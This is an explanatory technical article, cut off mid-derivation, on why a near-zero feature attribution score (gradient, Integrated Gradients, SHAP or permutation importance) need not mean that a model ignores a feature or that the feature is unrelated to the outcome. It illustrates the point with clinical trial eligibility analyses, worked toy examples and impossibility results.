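# What a low feature attribution score shows about a model and its data

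## What does a feature attribution score measure, and what could a score near zero mean?

Feature attribution methods explain how a machine learning model arrives at its output. The model takes in features, single pieces of information such as a patient's age or the brightness of a pixel, and returns a prediction. An attribution method gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to one prediction, or to the model's performance over many. Engineers use the scores to find faults, such as a model diagnosing disease from a watermark on the X-ray. Scientists use them to learn about the process that produced the data. High scores get most of the attention, but people also act on low ones, by no longer measuring a feature or by concluding that it is unrelated to the outcome.

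### Eligibility rules in lung cancer trials

Cancer drug trials admit only patients who meet eligibility criteria, such as a minimum platelet count. Eight in ten patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer fail to qualify, according to *AI Expands the Reach of Clinical Trials* (2021), a news piece from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. In *Nature* that year, Ruishan Liu, James Zou and colleagues presented Trial Pathfinder, a program that estimates from health records how much each criterion matters. They ran it on the records of 61,094 patients and concluded that several common criteria had "minimal effect" and that looser rules could double the number of patients who qualify.

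The program scores criteria with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the parties that produced it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes Liu's team as saying that values close to zero belonged to "eligibility criteria that had no effect on the hazard ratio" of overall survival. The hazard ratio compares the death rate of patients on the drug with that of a comparison group. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 favours the drug.

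In Trial Pathfinder, an eligibility criterion's score is its average contribution to the hazard ratio over all combinations of criteria, according to *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment*. The score does not come from computing Shapley values on a model that predicts survival from age and blood counts. *Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria*, which applies a revised version of the method to nine trials in multiple myeloma, shows the steps most clearly. An analyst picks a set of criteria, selects the patients in the records who satisfy them, and weights those patients so that the drug group and the comparison group resemble each other. The analyst then fits a survival model, reads off the hazard ratio, and repeats the process with one more criterion added.

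Suppose there are two criteria, A and B, and the hazard ratio is 0.80 with neither, 0.74 with A alone, 0.80 with B alone and 0.76 with both. Adding A lowers the ratio by 0.06 if A comes first and by 0.04 if it comes after B, so A's Shapley value is the average, −0.05. Adding B changes nothing if B comes first and raises the ratio by 0.02 if it comes after A, so B's value is +0.01. The two values add up to −0.04, the change from 0.80 to 0.76.

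So the "no effect" claim is narrower than it sounds, because it concerns a statistic of patient records that is re-estimated for each cohort. A low platelet count could double the risk of death in both groups and leave the ratio of their risks about the same. The platelet criterion would then score near zero even though platelet count matters a great deal to survival.

A score can also be near zero because the records contain almost nothing to compute it from. In *Data-driven trial design*, Makgoeng, Gamalo and colleagues (2026) applied a modified Trial Pathfinder to trials of the drug dupilumab in asthma and in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They also interpret values near zero as suggesting no significant effect. In their asthma records, the rule against parasitic infection excluded none of the 11,041 patients on dupilumab and fewer than a hundred of the roughly 993,000 in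 the comparison group. The rule's score would therefore almost certainly be near zero even if parasitic infection changed the drug's effect.

The myeloma researchers guard against this. If a criterion excludes fewer than 5% of patients, they classify the evidence on it as insufficient, and they resample the records 1,000 times to calculate an interval for every score. Even so, results from one of their two databases supported removing the rules against earlier HIV infection, heart problems, and asthma or COPD, while results from the other were uncertain, possibly because more of its values were missing.

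Bilodeau and colleagues present the lung cancer sentence as an example of using a score to infer how a model would behave if an input changed. The example fits their proofs a bit loosely, because the proofs concern features that vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, and an eligibility criterion is either on or off. Still, the inference they object to is common, and people mostly make it about ordinary trained models.

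### From the world to the score

A process in the world, such as the course of a disease, produces outcomes. An ordinary model is trained on data that record part of this process, and an attribution method then computes scores from the model. Information about the process can be lost during recording, training or attribution, and a loss at any of these steps can affect the scores.

A hospital might train a model to predict which patients will be readmitted within a month and find that whether a patient lives alone has an attribution score near zero. One possible explanation is that living alone has no bearing on readmission.

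A score near zero could also mean that the pattern exists but the model did not learn it. The records may contain too few people who live alone, or the model may be too simple to represent the pattern. The model may also have got the same information from another column, such as marital status, instead of this one.

Another possibility is that the model learned the pattern but the score doesn't reflect it. In that case, the predictions change depending on whether a person lives alone, but the method computed the score at an input, or against a baseline, where that change doesn't show.

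The score is the same in all three cases, but the hospital should respond differently to each. If there is no pattern, it can stop asking at intake whether patients live alone. If there is a pattern that the model failed to learn, the hospital may be missing a useful warning sign. If the score is wrong, the model is treating people who live alone differently while staff believe it isn't.

Concluding from a low score that a feature is unrelated to the outcome therefore takes two inferences. The first is from the low score to the claim that the model does not use the feature, meaning that its output never changes when the feature changes and the others stay fixed. The second is from that claim to the conclusion that the feature is unrelated to the outcome in the data. Either inference can fail while the other holds, and how they fail depends a good deal on how the method computes its score.

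### Four ways to compute a score

The simplest score is the gradient, the slope of the model's output in one feature at the input in question. If the slope is 3, raising the feature by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. The slope only describes small changes around that input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though lowering x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. This also happens in trained networks. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, computed gradients for images of a handwritten zero. The gradients nearly vanished on the images that the network classified most confidently, because its output had levelled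 off there, as f has at x = 2.

Sundararajan and his co-authors designed Integrated Gradients to get around this. The method needs a baseline, a reference input x′ that stands for the absence of information; for images they suggest an all-black picture. It moves from the baseline to the actual input x in a straight line, adds up the slope in feature i along the way, and multiplies the result by the distance that the feature travelled:

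$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example above, with 0 as the baseline and 2 as the input, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores of all features add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Every score, including a score of zero, is relative to the baseline.

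SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, applies the Shapley value to a model's features. Write N for the set of all n features and v(S) for the output to expect when only the features in the subset S are known. The score of feature i is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

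The bracketed term is the change from learning feature i when the features in S are already known. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The trial example used the same calculation, with criteria in place of features and the hazard ratio under the criteria in S as v(S). With 30 features there are more than a billion subsets, so in practice software estimates the sum from a sample of them.

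Everything now hangs on v, as Raskutti and colleagues stress: a zero under one choice of v means something different from a zero under another. Most models cannot run with half their inputs missing, so somebody has to decide how to fill the gaps. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, set out the two usual choices:

$$v^{\mathrm{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \qquad\qquad v^{\mathrm{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

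Here x_S stands for the known values and S̄ for the omitted features. Interventional SHAP, on the left, fills in the omitted features with values from the whole dataset, regardless of the known values, so it may pair a very large waist with a very low body weight. Observational SHAP, on the right, fills them in with values drawn from their distribution given the known ones. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP observationally, then assumed independent features to simplify the computation, which gives the interventional version. That version is now more common because sampling from the conditional distribution is hard.

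Interventional and observational SHAP can disagree about the same feature. Suppose that waist circumference and body mass index (BMI) follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, and that a model returns the waist measurement in standard deviations from the average. For a person one standard deviation above average in both, interventional SHAP gives waist a score of 1 and BMI a score of 0. In the observational version, learning the BMI first raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, and learning it after the waist adds nothing. BMI's score is the average of these two changes, 0.4, even though the model doesn't use BMI, and waist gets the remaining 0.6.

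Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same thing in survey data on 25,535 people in the United States. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and left BMI out on purpose. BMI scored zero under interventional SHAP and did not under observational SHAP, because it correlates with features that the model does use. (The name "interventional" is a little unfortunate. The intervention is on the model's inputs, and nothing happens to any patient.)

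Permutation importance measures how much accuracy a model loses on some dataset when one feature's column is shuffled, so that each row gets the value of some other row. A score of zero means that shuffling did not reduce accuracy. Calculating the score requires the recorded outcomes. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, as defined above, do not require them, and would return a full set of scores even for a model fitted to random labels. A permutation importance score also describes one particular model. Fisher (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, points out that a variable can be important to one well-performing model and unimportant to another, and proposes reporting the range of its importance across all the well-performing models in a chosen class.

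An input can score zero under one attribution method but not under another, even when the function is simple enough to check by hand. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that returns the smaller of two inputs. The baseline is 0 for both inputs and their actual values are 1 and 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients credits the whole rise to the first input and none to the second, because the first is smaller all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley calculation credits half to each, because neither input can raise the output while the other is still at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one answer over the other "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

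### One prediction or a whole dataset

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP each score features for a single prediction. For a linear model, interventional SHAP reduces to β_i(x_i − μ_i), the feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean. A patient of exactly average age then scores zero for age, even if age is the strongest feature in the model. This zero is correct because the score measures how far this patient's age moved the prediction away from the average. It does not support a conclusion about the model as a whole.

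For statements of that kind, people usually average the absolute SHAP values over many data points:

$$\bar\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\big|\phi_i(x)\big|$$

Without the absolute value, positive scores for patients whose age raises the prediction would cancel out negative scores for those whose age lowers it. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, scientific researchers typically rank the features by this average, interpret those at the top and discard those at the bottom.

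Averaging over everyone hides rare features, though. Suppose one patient in a thousand has an allergy that raises a linear model's predicted risk by 50 percentage points. The allergy's SHAP value is almost 0.5 for those patients, but its average absolute value over all patients is about 0.001. A researcher who drops every feature with an average below 0.01 would drop the allergy, even though it affects those patients' predictions most.

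### Five senses in which a feature can be irrelevant

Much of the trouble with low scores comes from switching between different meanings of "irrelevant". Raskutti and colleagues distinguish five senses, each with an exact condition that must hold.

- A feature is *marginally* irrelevant if, taken alone, it carries no information about the outcome. Where two switches work the same staircase lamp, the position of the lower switch alone is no clue to whether the lamp is on.
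- It is *conditionally* irrelevant if it adds no information to what the other features already give. A forecast of ice cream sales that includes the temperature in Celsius gains nothing from the temperature in Fahrenheit.
- It is irrelevant in the *risk-based* sense if dropping it costs no accuracy, so that the best available predictor without it does as well as the best one with it. If rush hour makes a bus less punctual but no later on average, a passenger who has to name one expected arrival time can ignore it.
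- It is *functionally* irrelevant if the model's output never changes with it. Humidity is functionally irrelevant to a thermostat that responds only to temperature.
- It is *causally* irrelevant if changing it would not change the outcome. Turning the needle of a barometer by hand does nothing to the weather.

A feature can be irrelevant in one sense and relevant in another. The position of the staircase switch tells you whether the light is on only if you also know the position of the other switch. The barometer needle helps predict the weather but doesn't influence it. Rush hour affects how far off the estimate for the bus may be, but a single expected time can't show that.

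The risk-based sense is the least fixed, because it depends on how one measures accuracy and which predictors one allows. Raskutti and colleagues give an example with a number and its square, which can be restated in terms of land prices. For square plots, the area is conditionally irrelevant because it adds no information once the length of a side is known. But if the price is proportional to the area and the only predictors allowed are weighted sums of the inputs, removing the area makes the predictions worse, because a weighted sum cannot square the side.

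Unlike the others, functional irrelevance depends only on the model, not on outcomes. It means that the model does not use the feature at all. It also has weaker, local forms. For example, a gradient of zero shows only that the output is flat in the feature at that point.

Raskutti and colleagues simulated data from ten known mechanisms to see how far the senses of relevance diverge. In one, hidden variables drive both the outcome and six measured features. Those six are relevant in every sense except the causal one. In another, each variable in a chain influences the next, and the last one influences the outcome. The early variables cause the outcome, and each is informative on its own, but they are irrelevant in the conditional, risk-based and functional senses because they affect the outcome only through the last variable. A model can therefore predict the outcome without the early variables,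 even though they might be a good place to start for someone who wants to change it.

Some of these senses coincide under certain conditions, and evidence for one is then evidence for the other. Randomisation is the easiest case. If chance alone decides which value of a feature each person gets, as when a trial assigns treatments at random, the feature is marginally irrelevant exactly when it is causally irrelevant. Platelet counts and most other entries in a patient record are not assigned at random, so the two kinds of irrelevance need separate arguments.

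## Can a model depend on an input that scores zero?

A model can depend on an input that scores zero. Most attribution methods give a score of zero to an input the model never uses, but they can also give zero to an input that changes the prediction, when its positive and negative effects cancel out. Similarly, a bank balance ends the month where it started if nobody touched the account, but also if £500 came in and £500 went out.

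### The guarantee for unused inputs

In SHAP with a single baseline, v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their actual values and all the others have their baseline values. Adding feature i to S changes that feature from its baseline value to its actual one and changes no other input. If the model doesn't use feature i, this can't change the output, so every bracketed term in the Shapley formula is zero. The feature's score is the weighted sum of those terms, so it is zero too. Interventional SHAP averages such scores over many baselines, and an average of zeros is zero. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) gives this proof.

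Gradient and Integrated Gradients scores are both zero for an unused feature, because the model's slope in that feature is zero everywhere. Permutation importance is also zero, because shuffling an unused column doesn't change any prediction. Observational SHAP is the exception, since it gave BMI a score of 0.4 in a model that used only waist circumference. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) reports that some researchers have argued that interventional SHAP is the better choice because it always gives an unused feature zero.

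The guarantee therefore means that if interventional SHAP or Integrated Gradients, computed exactly, gives a feature a non-zero score, the model uses that feature. A zero score does not show whether the model uses it. Raskutti and colleagues examined whether a zero from each of fourteen methods establishes the kind of irrelevance that the method is meant to detect. It does for four of them, but none of those four is meant to detect whether the model uses the feature at all.

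A feature can affect a classifier's output without that effect showing up in the Shapley values, even when the classifier has only two yes/no inputs. Strumbelj and Kononenko, arguing for Shapley values in 2010, wrote that "any effect the features might have" on the output would show up in the scores. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) quote that sentence to refute it in *Explainability is NOT a Game*.

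### Cancellation in SHAP

Suppose two independent inputs are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the model's outputs are as follows.

| | Second input = 0 | Second input = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **First input = 0** | 0 | 1 |
| **First input = 1** | 3 | 0 |

The prediction to explain is the one at (1,1), where the output is 0. SHAP needs the expected output for every set of known inputs:

- with neither input known, (0 + 1 + 3 + 0)/4 = 1;
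- with only the first known, (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5;
- with only the second known, (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5;
- with both known, 0.

Adding the first input before the second raises the expected output from 1 to 1.5, a contribution of +0.5. Adding it after the second lowers the expected output from 0.5 to 0, a contribution of −0.5. Its SHAP value is the average of these two contributions, which is zero. Yet flipping the first input from 1 to 0 changes the output from 0 to 1.

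The second input contributes −0.5 if it comes first and −1.5 if it comes second, so its score is the average, −1. The two scores add up to −1, which is the actual output of 0 minus the average output of 1, so checking the total would not reveal a problem. Switching to observational SHAP would not reveal it either, because it gives the same scores when the inputs are independent.

The cancellation happens because the first input raises the output when the second is 0 and lowers it when the second is 1. It also depends on which prediction is being explained. At the two points where the second input is 0, the first input scores −1 and +1. SHAP values of zero across a whole dataset are therefore stronger evidence than a single zero that the model doesn't depend on an input, and under some conditions they prove it.

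*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) gives a higher-stakes example. An admissions model computes g + d − 2gd, where g is 1 for women and −1 for men, and d is 1 or −1 depending on the department, and admits anyone whose result is above zero. A woman who applies to department 1 gets 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies to the same department gets −1 + 1 + 2 = 2 and is admitted. If both variables average zero and are independent, the expected output for the woman is 0 with nothing known, 1 with only her gender known, 1 with only her department known, and 0 with both known. Gender contributes +1 when it is added first and −1 when it is added second, so its SHAP value is zero, and the same is true of department. An auditor looking for discrimination in her SHAP values would find none, although a man with the same application would have been admitted.

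Kumar and colleagues propose reporting a Shapley residual alongside each score. It measures how much a feature's contribution varies with the set of features already known, and it is zero only if the feature adds the same amount every time. Gender adds 1 in one case and subtracts 1 in the other, so its residual is not zero and the auditor has a warning. However, calculating the residual exactly requires the expected output for every subset of features, which is feasible only when there are few features.

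An input can also score zero because it determines which other inputs count. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example that can be restated as a lending rule. The model approves returning customers if their repayment history is good and new customers if their income is good. Half of all applicants are returning customers, half have a good history and half have a good income, all independently. Consider a returning customer with a good history and a good income. If only her history is known, learning that she is a returning customer raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, because the decision then depends on her history. If only her income is known, the same fact lowers the expected output from 0.75 to 0.5. If neither or both are known, it changes nothing. The rise and the fall cancel, so being a returning customer scores zero.

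Flipping that input would not change this woman's result either, because she qualifies both as a new customer and as a returning one. But an applicant with a bad history and a good income would get the loan only as a new customer. So although the zero does not mislead about her result, it would be wrong to conclude from it that the model ignores the input.

### Is cancellation a freak event?

These examples are small and deliberately built, which leaves open how much they matter. But they don't rely on outputs that jump between a few values, as Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) show in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*. They start from a table like the one above. In one version, the output is 1 whenever the first input is 1, and otherwise −5 or 3 depending on the second. At (1,1), the first input contributes +1 and −1, so it scores zero, while the second scores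 1. They then construct models with the same scores whose inputs vary continuously, whose output can change only at a limited rate, and which are as smooth as one likes.

They object to both scores because, at (1,1), the output can change only if the first input does. Their objection to the second input's score seems weaker to me than it does to them, but only because the model does use the second input whenever the first is 0. There is no similar justification for the first input's score of zero.

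Exact cancellation looks uncommon. Huang and Marques-Silva computed exact Shapley values for all 65,536 functions of four yes/no inputs, at every combination of input values. They call an input relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee that prediction. In 11.9% of the functions, a relevant input scored exactly zero at least once. These zeros made up 43,008 of the roughly 4.2 million scores, or about 1%. They found none in the decision trees they trained on six public datasets with six to ten inputs each. Raskutti and colleagues know of no work showing that cancellation is frequent in applications of causal Shapley values, a related method.

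Those counts cover only exact zeros, but people also discard inputs whose scores are merely small. If the output of 3 in the first example becomes 3.1, the first input scores 0.0125 at (1,1), and flipping it still moves the output by 1. How often trained models produce such near-cancellations is an open question. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) reports that two features, "Crime Against Person" and "Married", had SHAP scores of almost zero but scores that were not very low on two measures built on minimal sets like those above. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the paper assumes independent features, so its measures can count combinations of values that hardly ever occur.

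### Cancellation along a path

Integrated Gradients adds up slopes between the baseline and the input, and slopes have signs. Take f(x) = x(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The slope is 1 − 2x, which falls from 1 at the baseline to −1 at the input, so the score is

$$(1-0)\int_0^1 (1-2\alpha)\,d\alpha = 1 - 1 = 0$$

The first half of the path contributes +0.25 and the second half −0.25, so they sum to zero. The model is still sensitive to x at the input itself, where lowering x from 1 to 0.9 raises the output from 0 to 0.09.

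With only one input, completeness requires the score to equal f(1) − f(0), which is zero because both values are zero. Moving the baseline to 0.5 changes the score to −0.25. Blood sugar is a realistic case, since very low and very high readings are both dangerous. A patient with a very high reading might be compared with a baseline that has a very low reading but is otherwise identical. If the model predicts the same risk for both, blood sugar scores zero.

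When a model has several inputs, each input's score also depends on how the model behaves at points between the baseline and the case being explained, and these points may look nothing like that case. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, isolated this effect with a function of two inputs. They moved a localised bump in the function around a circle, always far from the point they were explaining, and recorded that point's scores. The Integrated Gradients scores changed substantially when the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to the point. So the model's behaviour far from a case can move an input's score towards zero or away from it.

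Their alternative replaces each point on the path with a cloud of points that gradually narrows around the input. This weakened the effect of the bump but didn't remove it. The method still sums signed contributions, so they can still cancel. Plotting the slope along the path before summing is a more direct check.

### Saturation and backup inputs

A score can also be zero without any cancelling. Picture an alarm with two smoke detectors, either of which is enough to set it off:

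$$f(x_1,x_2)=\min(1,\;x_1+x_2)$$

When both detectors report smoke, the inputs are (1,1) and their sum is 2, which is above the cap of 1. A small change in either input doesn't change the output, so both gradients are zero. Removing one detector's signal leaves a sum of 1 and the alarm still sounds, so each detector also scores zero when inputs are removed one at a time. An engineer who disconnected every input with a score of zero would disconnect both detectors.

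SHAP with a baseline of (0,0) does better, giving each detector a score of one half. The first detector added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, and SHAP averages over both orders. Integrated Gradients also gives each detector one half, because the slope is 1 until the midpoint of the path and 0 after that.

Shrikumar and colleagues drew attention to the problem with gradients in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016). They also found that layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score back through a network and does not obviously rely on gradients, reduces to the gradient times the input in piecewise linear networks, so its score is zero wherever the gradient is. Their own method, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, and the two can differ even where the gradient is zero. A later version, in *Learning Important Features Through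 Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), can also treat positive and negative contributions separately, which reveals some dependencies that other methods miss.

Classifiers tend to saturate when they are confident. Many two-class networks compute a raw score and use a sigmoid to convert it into a probability p. The gradient of p with respect to any input is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the raw score. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999, so the gradient shrinks about 250-fold even if the raw score responds to the input as before.

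The vanishing gradients on handwritten zeros are an example. Raskutti and colleagues compared five methods of scoring pixels on ten images, the five the network classified most confidently and the five it classified least confidently. Where the gradient maps were almost blank, multiplying the gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline did not help, since a gradient of zero stays zero. Integrated Gradients, computed in ten steps from the baseline to the image, still produced clear patterns because the gradients were large partway along the path.

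This blank map is unlikely to mislead anyone, because the network can't have ignored the whole image. A map in which most pixels have saturated and a few have not would be easier to misread. The study covers ten images of one digit and has no independent record of which pixels the network relies on, so its evidence that gradients can be blank is stronger than its evidence that the Integrated Gradients maps are right. The SHAP maps were diffuse, possibly because the researchers sampled only 7,300 subsets of pixels.

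Every feature can score zero at once if others can replace it. Raskutti and colleagues also analysed 461 breast tumours with MinSHAP, a variant that uses a feature's smallest contribution across the subsets instead of its average. They measured contributions to predictive accuracy. All 300 molecular features scored zero, even though a classifier trained on the same features could tell the two tumour types apart moderately well. The features were highly correlated, so almost every one was dispensable given some set of the others.

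Permutation importance can be zero for a feature the model depends on when accuracy means the share of correct yes/no answers. Suppose shuffling a column lowers a patient's predicted risk from 0.9 to 0.7 and the cut-off is 0.5. The answer is "high risk" both times. If shuffling changes no patient's answer, the feature scores zero, even though it changed this patient's predicted risk by 0.2. An error measure that uses the predicted probabilities would usually detect the change.

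### Averaging over people

A partial dependence curve shows the average prediction as one input varies. The analyst sets the input to some value for everyone in the dataset, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. Suppose the model is f = x₁·x₂, and x₂ is 1 for half the people and −1 for the other half. Raising x₁ by 1 raises the output by 1 for the first half and lowers it by 1 for the second. The average is zero at every value of x₁, so the curve is flat. If a drug helps half the patients and harms the rest equally, a model of its effect would produce the same flat curve for the dose.

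The curve accurately shows the average, which is all it measures. Drawing a separate curve for each person reveals the dependence, because half of the curves rise and half fall. Accumulated local effects, a related method that averages slopes among people with similar values of x₁, doesn't reveal it if the two inputs are independent, because those slopes also average zero.

SHAP does register this interaction. If x₁ is also 1 or −1 with equal probability, each input scores one half at (1,1), because knowing either one alone leaves the expected output at 0 and knowing both raises it to 1. Across the population, x₁ scores +½ for half the people and −½ for the others, so its signed average is zero but its average absolute score is one half. In a linear model, the signed average is zero for every feature, because each score is proportional to the feature's signed distance from its mean, and those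 distances cancel out.

Taking absolute values before averaging prevents this cancellation, but a large effect on a few patients can still produce a small average, as with the rare allergy. An effect of 0.30 on one patient in a hundred, with no effect on the rest, averages 0.003, the same as an effect of 0.003 on every patient. Reporting the largest change alongside the average distinguishes the two cases.

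The most general check is to vary only that input, over its whole range and for many different people, and watch the output. If the output changes even once, the model uses the input. If it never changes, the evidence is weaker, because the values of the other inputs may have hidden the effect in every case tested. For example, if either of two smoke detectors can set off an alarm, switching the first on or off makes no difference while the second is on.

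| Method | What can make the score zero although the model uses the input | Check that would expose the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The output has levelled off at this point | Compare the output at distant values of the input; use the raw score instead of the probability |
| Integrated Gradients | Positive and negative slopes cancel along the path | Plot the slope along the path; try other baselines |
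| SHAP for one prediction | Contributions cancel across subsets of the other inputs | List the contributions before averaging; compute the Shapley residual |
| Removing one input at a time | Another input serves as a backup | Remove inputs in pairs or groups |
| Permutation importance | Predictions move without crossing the cut-off | Measure the change in the predicted probabilities |
| Partial dependence curve | Opposite effects in different people average out | Draw one curve per person |
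| Average signed score | Positive and negative scores cancel across people | Average the absolute scores |
| Average absolute score | A large effect in a few people shrinks to almost nothing | Report the largest scores as well |

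## When does a zero score prove that the model ignores an input?

A single SHAP value of zero proves that a model ignores a feature only if we know something else about the model. In a linear model, for example, a feature's score is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, so if a patient who is older than average scores zero for age, the coefficient must be zero and the model ignores age for everyone. Without such knowledge, proving that the model ignores a feature requires zeros at many more inputs, including some that never occur in the data.

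### Zero at one input

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that we can conclude little from the scores at one input when the attribution method is complete and linear. In their theorem, a method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output at that input and its average output over many baselines. A method is linear if the scores for the sum of two models equal the sums of the two models' scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

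Consider a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) and so on. Both methods then give feature j the score

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\big[f_j(X_j)\big]$$

This compares the output at one value of the feature with the average output over all its values, without using the slope at x_j.

Suppose a model's only feature is blood pressure, recorded as a percentile, so that the values spread evenly from 0 to 100. The patient is at the 20th percentile. Now take three models that all return 0 for this patient and 0 for everybody outside the range from the 10th to the 30th percentile. Inside that range the models differ:

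- the first returns 0 throughout;
- the second rises steadily from −1 to 1;
- the third falls steadily from 1 to −1.

All three models' outputs average zero, so blood pressure scores zero in each. Yet the first model ignores blood pressure, while a slightly higher reading would raise this patient's output in the second and lower it in the third. Nonzero scores are no more reliable. If all three models returned −1 outside the range, their averages would drop to −0.8 and blood pressure would score 0.8 in each, whether the output near the patient's reading was flat, rising or falling.

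Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this by treating attribution scores as the basis for a hypothesis test about the model. The null hypothesis might be that the model's output is constant near the input, and the alternative that it changes there. Given the scores, the test rejects the null hypothesis with some probability. Its specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true (one minus the type I error, or false alarm, rate). Its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false (one minus the type II error, or miss, rate). Each is measured on the model for which it is lowest.

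The theorem needs two assumptions. The class of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that behave one way near the input and quite differently elsewhere, a condition that neural networks easily meet. And the neighbourhood in question must not contain all the baseline data, because the proof adjusts the average by changing the model outside it. Under these assumptions, every test based on the scores satisfies

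$$\text{specificity} \;\le\; 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

The proof constructs two models with identical scores, one satisfying the null hypothesis and the other the alternative. The first two blood pressure models are such a pair. Because the scores are identical, the test rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability h for both models, so its sensitivity is at most h and its specificity at most 1 − h. A biased coin that comes up "reject" with probability h does at least as well without using the model. If a test detects a dependency at least 90% of the time on every model that has one, it must also raise a false alarm at least 90% of the time on some model that has none.

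The bound applies to any rule for interpreting the scores that uses no other information. Bilodeau and colleagues apply it to several practical tasks, including algorithmic recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a better decision. If income scores zero in a rejected loan application, the applicant can't conclude that a higher income wouldn't have helped. Another task is the search for spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray. A score of zero for the watermark doesn't prove that the model ignores it.

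### Zero at every data point

A model may use a feature even if the feature's average absolute SHAP value is zero, which means its score is zero at every data point. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show this with an example that has two features and data that all lie on a ring. The output clearly varies with the first feature, but that feature's interventional SHAP value is zero everywhere on the ring.

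In an example small enough to check by hand, a model uses the horizontal position and height of a Ferris wheel gondola to predict how fast it is rising. The wheel turns anticlockwise, and the data include gondolas equally often at the far left, far right, bottom and top. The table of the model's outputs shows these four positions in bold.

| | Bottom | Middle height | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 3 | **−1** | 3 |
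| **Centre** | **0** | 0 | **0** |
| **Right** | −3 | **1** | −3 |

The bold outputs are correct. Gondolas on the right are rising, those on the left are sinking, and those at the top and bottom are moving sideways. No gondola can be at any of the other five positions, so the data don't constrain the outputs there.

To score the gondola on the left, interventional SHAP needs four expected outputs:

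- with nothing known, the average over the data, which is 0;
- with only the height known, −1/4 + 0 + 1/4 = 0, because a quarter of the gondolas are on the left, half in the centre and a quarter on the right;
- with only the horizontal position known, 3/4 − 1/2 + 3/4 = 1, by the same weights for the three heights;
- with both known, −1.

Horizontal position contributes +1 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second, so it scores zero. For the gondola on the right, the signs are reversed and the score is still zero. At the top and bottom, every term is zero. Horizontal position therefore scores zero at every data point and the whole attribution goes to height, even though only horizontal position shows whether a gondola at middle height is rising or sinking.

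The misleading +1 comes from the outputs of 3 in the left-hand corners. Interventional SHAP combines "left" with heights taken from the rest of the data, so it evaluates the model at places where no gondola can be. These places lie outside the data support, the set of combinations that can occur. A model's outputs there don't affect its accuracy, but they do affect its scores. People can also deliberately build models so that such scores don't reveal their dependence on a feature.

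Observational SHAP would detect this dependence. It fills in only heights that occur together with "left", so it gives horizontal position a score of −1 for the left-hand gondola. But it would also bring back non-zero scores for features the model doesn't use, such as BMI.

### Shuffling the columns first

Bhattacharjee and colleagues still use interventional SHAP, but they compute it on the extended support, which is every combination of values that the features take separately, whether or not those values ever occur together. For the wheel, this is all nine positions in the table.

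Under their definition, a feature *can be discarded* over a set of inputs if any two inputs in the set that agree on all the other features get the same output. Someone who knew only the other features could then still work out the model's output. The definition applies to the model without retraining, and a feature that meets it may still be related to the outcome.

They prove in their first theorem that a feature can be discarded over the extended support exactly when its SHAP value is zero at every point there. The extended support includes every real combination of feature values, so the feature can then be discarded for the real data too.

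With two features, the proof takes only a few lines. Write a(x₂) for the output averaged over the first feature, b(x₁) for the output averaged over the second, and c for the overall average. Setting the first feature's SHAP value to zero and rearranging gives

$$f(x_1,x_2) = a(x_2) - b(x_1) + c$$

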